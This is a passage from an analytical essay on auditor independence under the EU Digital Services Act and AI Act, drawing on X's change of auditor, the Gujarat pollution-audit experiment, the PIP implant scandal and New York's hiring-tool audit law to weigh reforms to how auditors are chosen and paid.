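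BDO could judge X by the earlier, vaguer standard because the audited period ended before the Commission published its guidelines on minors. But in its reply, X (2025) dates BDO's report to 1 September 2025, about seven weeks after the guidelines appeared, so BDO could have warned X that the standard had changed.

As part of its audit of X, BDO assessed its own compliance with the independence rules and reached a positive conclusion. It declared that it provides X with "related permissible professional services" but did not list them. To the extent the law allows, it accepts no responsibility to anyone but X for its opinions, although it names the Commission and the national regulator as intended users of the report. Auditors commonly limit their liability this way, but it is odd in an audit that exists to help regulators.

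Albert adds that a UK regulator fined BDO £6.5 million in late 2025 for faking audit evidence over several years. That case was unrelated to X or the DSA.

### What the change of auditor proves

Albert argues that X replaced FTI with BDO, a firm it could expect to withhold its opinions. The order of events fits this explanation but does not prove it. BDO may have been cheaper, or FTI may not have wanted to continue.

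X is unlikely to have dropped FTI over the negative overall opinion alone. Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026), who work for KPMG, report that every audit in the first round except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions. Yet 17 of the 19 services kept their auditors, and Pornhub kept FTI after a negative conclusion on protecting minors. If X did drop FTI for its criticism, the negative findings on systemic risk are the more likely reason, since no other company had received any.

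FTI's harsher conclusions about X do not prove that it was more independent than EY or KPMG. Holznagel points out that X might comply less than other platforms. To separate the auditor's attitude from the client's behaviour, two firms would have to audit the same platform over the same period.

The case shows that a company can replace a critical auditor after one year without publicly explaining why. Other audit firms now know this, whatever X's motive was.

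### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in India provides much better evidence on how payment affects auditors. In the state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories over two years. They randomly selected about half of the factories for the new system, which made four changes:

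- Factories no longer chose their auditors, who received their assignments at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of factories.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air. The repeat measurements showed that the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors invented convenient numbers rather than measured badly.

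Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from honest firms replacing dishonest ones. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how much emissions vary between factories.

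Because the factories got the changes as a package, the experiment cannot show how much central payment would have achieved without the repeat measurements. The results also apply better to some DSA duties than to others. A second engineer can measure the same chimney, and a second auditor can check whether an advertising database is complete or a feed setting works, but nobody can remeasure a platform's effect on public debate in the same way. An auditor who wants to please a client can do so more easily when assessing that effect, and a regulator would have more trouble proving it.

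### Breast implants with a valid certificate

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants that needed approval from a notified body. The company filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Its notified body, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then around 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP's implants, and some estimates are higher.

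A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland. She argued that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that PIP was not using the approved gel. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test the devices or examine business records. They had to act only if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. French courts disagreed about TÜV Rheinland's liability, and a Paris appeal court found it negligent in 2021.

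PIP deliberately deceived its notified body, so the scandal does not prove that fees made TÜV Rheinland lenient. An assessor on a public salary who announced every visit could have missed the fraud too. But a notified body that competes for clients has little reason to make surprise visits if the law does not require them and its competitors do not make them.

EU law now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits to manufacturers of higher-risk medical devices at least once every five years. Annex VII of the AI Act requires periodic audits but does not require any of them to be unannounced. A useful equivalent for the stadium's face-recognition system would be to test the version in use there without telling its maker first, because the maker could otherwise prepare a better version for the notified body.

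### New York's audits of hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers tools like the bank's. An employer that uses software to score or rank candidates must have had an independent auditor check it for bias within the past year, and must publish a summary of the audit. The auditor must not have helped to develop or use the tool, and must not work for, or have a financial interest in, the employer or the tool's vendor. The employer or vendor can still choose the auditor and pay for the audit.

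The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If the tool shortlists 30% of men and 24% of women, the women's ratio is 0.24 ÷ 0.30, or 0.8. The law does not set a minimum ratio.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers. Of these, 18 had posted audit reports and 13 had posted the notices that tell candidates about the tool. The other employers may not have broken the law, because an employer needs an audit only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human decisions, and each employer judges for itself whether it does. Outsiders therefore cannot tell an employer that is ignoring the law from one that is exempt.

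Official checks were also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City enforces the law. The city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

New York's rules on auditors' independence achieved little because most employers could decide that they did not need an auditor. The DSA avoids this problem because the Commission designates the services that need an audit. The problem partly remains under the AI Act, where a provider can conclude that its own system is not high-risk.

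### Why competition does not solve the problem

Audit firms often argue that they have a reputation to protect, because an opinion from a firm known for leniency is worth little. This argument holds if the client needs to convince somebody, such as a bank deciding whether to lend to it. But a company that runs a very large service needs an audit report because the law requires one, so it may be content with a report that convinces nobody, as long as it doesn't cause trouble.

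Before the DSA became law, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2021) warned in *Taming the Few* of what they call audit capture, in which an auditor begins to serve its client's interests instead of the public's. They considered the risk high under the DSA because the only customers are a few very powerful companies. An accountant who loses one small business as a client can find another, but there are only 28 very large services to audit, and some companies own several.

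In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) are more concerned about who does the audits. They expected the traditional accountancy firms to take over the market and bring their standard procedures. Specialists in testing algorithms might then work as subcontractors with tight deadlines and little influence on the conclusions. The prediction about the market has largely come true, since three accountancy firms did most of the first audits.

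Auditors of algorithms also want some of the rules changed. For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) identified 438 people and 189 organisations in or near the field, surveyed 152 of the people and interviewed ten leading figures. They recommended compulsory independent audits against clear standards, publication of the main findings for others to review, and a larger role for the people a system might harm. They also recommended that auditors be formally evaluated and perhaps accredited. Auditors benefit from compulsory audits, but a duty to publish findings is less obviously in their interest because it lets others find their mistakes.

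Power (1997) argues in *The Audit Society* that auditors often check an organisation's own controls because these are easier to examine than the work the controls are meant to improve. In his account, the organisation learns to produce the right documents, the audit reassures everybody, and each scandal leads to demands for more audits. Power calls such audits "rituals of verification".

This can happen without corruption, and an auditor paid by the state could also spend its time checking documents. Albert similarly warns that even FTI's critical audit of X risked reinforcing the focus on procedure. Changing how auditors are paid would therefore need to come with better tests.

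### Changing who chooses and who pays

While the DSA was still a draft, the Counter Extremism Project (2021), a non-profit group, proposed paying auditors from an industry-wide fund. It also wanted companies to change auditors every few years and to keep auditing separate from consulting. The final law includes the ten-year limit and restrictions on other services, but no fund.

A fund would be practical because the Commission already charges very large services a yearly supervision fee, capped at 0.05% of their worldwide net income, and could collect money for audits in a similar way. The companies pay for the audits now, so their costs need not rise much. However, the Commission would need staff who can judge auditors' bids, and someone would have to decide how much work each audit requires.

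The fund would achieve little if companies still chose their auditors, because audit firms would still compete to please them. But if the Commission chose, companies could object that the authority investigating them had also picked their auditor, and auditors might become reluctant to contradict the Commission. A lottery among qualified firms would avoid both problems, but once firms that advise the platform are excluded, only one or two may be left.

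Lawmakers could also copy the compromise that the AI Act applies to systems the AI Office supervises, in which the Commission selects the notified body and the provider pays it. This would not require a fund.

### Longer terms, accreditation and repeat tests

Rotation brings in an auditor with no past conclusions to defend. But the new team has to learn how a complicated platform works, and compulsory changes every two or three years would waste much of what each team had learned. The X case shows that a company can also use a change of auditor to escape criticism.

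A fixed term of perhaps four years, with no early dismissal and no renewal, would reduce that danger. The auditor could not lose the contract by being strict or extend it by being lenient. EU law on financial audits offers a partial model. It allows a company to dismiss its auditor only on proper grounds, which exclude disagreements about accounting treatment or audit procedures. A similar rule in the DSA would also need a minimum term, because a company with a one-year contract can let it expire.

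Accreditation would improve auditors' competence more than their independence. An accrediting body could require auditors to show they can test a recommender system, and could exclude firms that repeatedly miss obvious breaches. But TÜV Rheinland had official approval throughout the PIP fraud. The cost of accreditation could also keep out university teams and small specialist firms, which would leave the large accountancy firms with even less competition.

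Audit firms say they already protect their independence. BDO follows an international code of ethics and requires its client-facing staff to take independence training, pass a test and confirm every year that they comply. Such procedures can catch an employee who owns shares in a client, but they do less to reduce the firm's own incentive to keep the client. To ease firms' fear of legal claims, lawmakers could protect auditors who reach a careful conclusion in good faith, and then require auditors to reach a conclusion even during an investigation.

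Repeating some of the auditors' tests, as in Gujarat, would be a cheaper first step. Each year the Commission could pick a few duties from every audit, without telling auditors in advance which ones, then repeat the tests and publish any differences. This would work only if auditors recorded their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and many public reports do not show that they do.

Outside researchers could also do some of this checking. They do not depend on the company for fees, and they can use their own accounts to test whether a setting works. They can't replace the auditor, who also has access to staff and internal controls. They would be safer if the law protected careful tests made in the public interest.

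The Commission could require more detailed descriptions of tests without a new law, because Article 37 of the DSA lets it set rules on audit procedures, methods and report templates. Taking the choice of auditor away from the company would probably require the Parliament and member states to amend the DSA, which would take longer.
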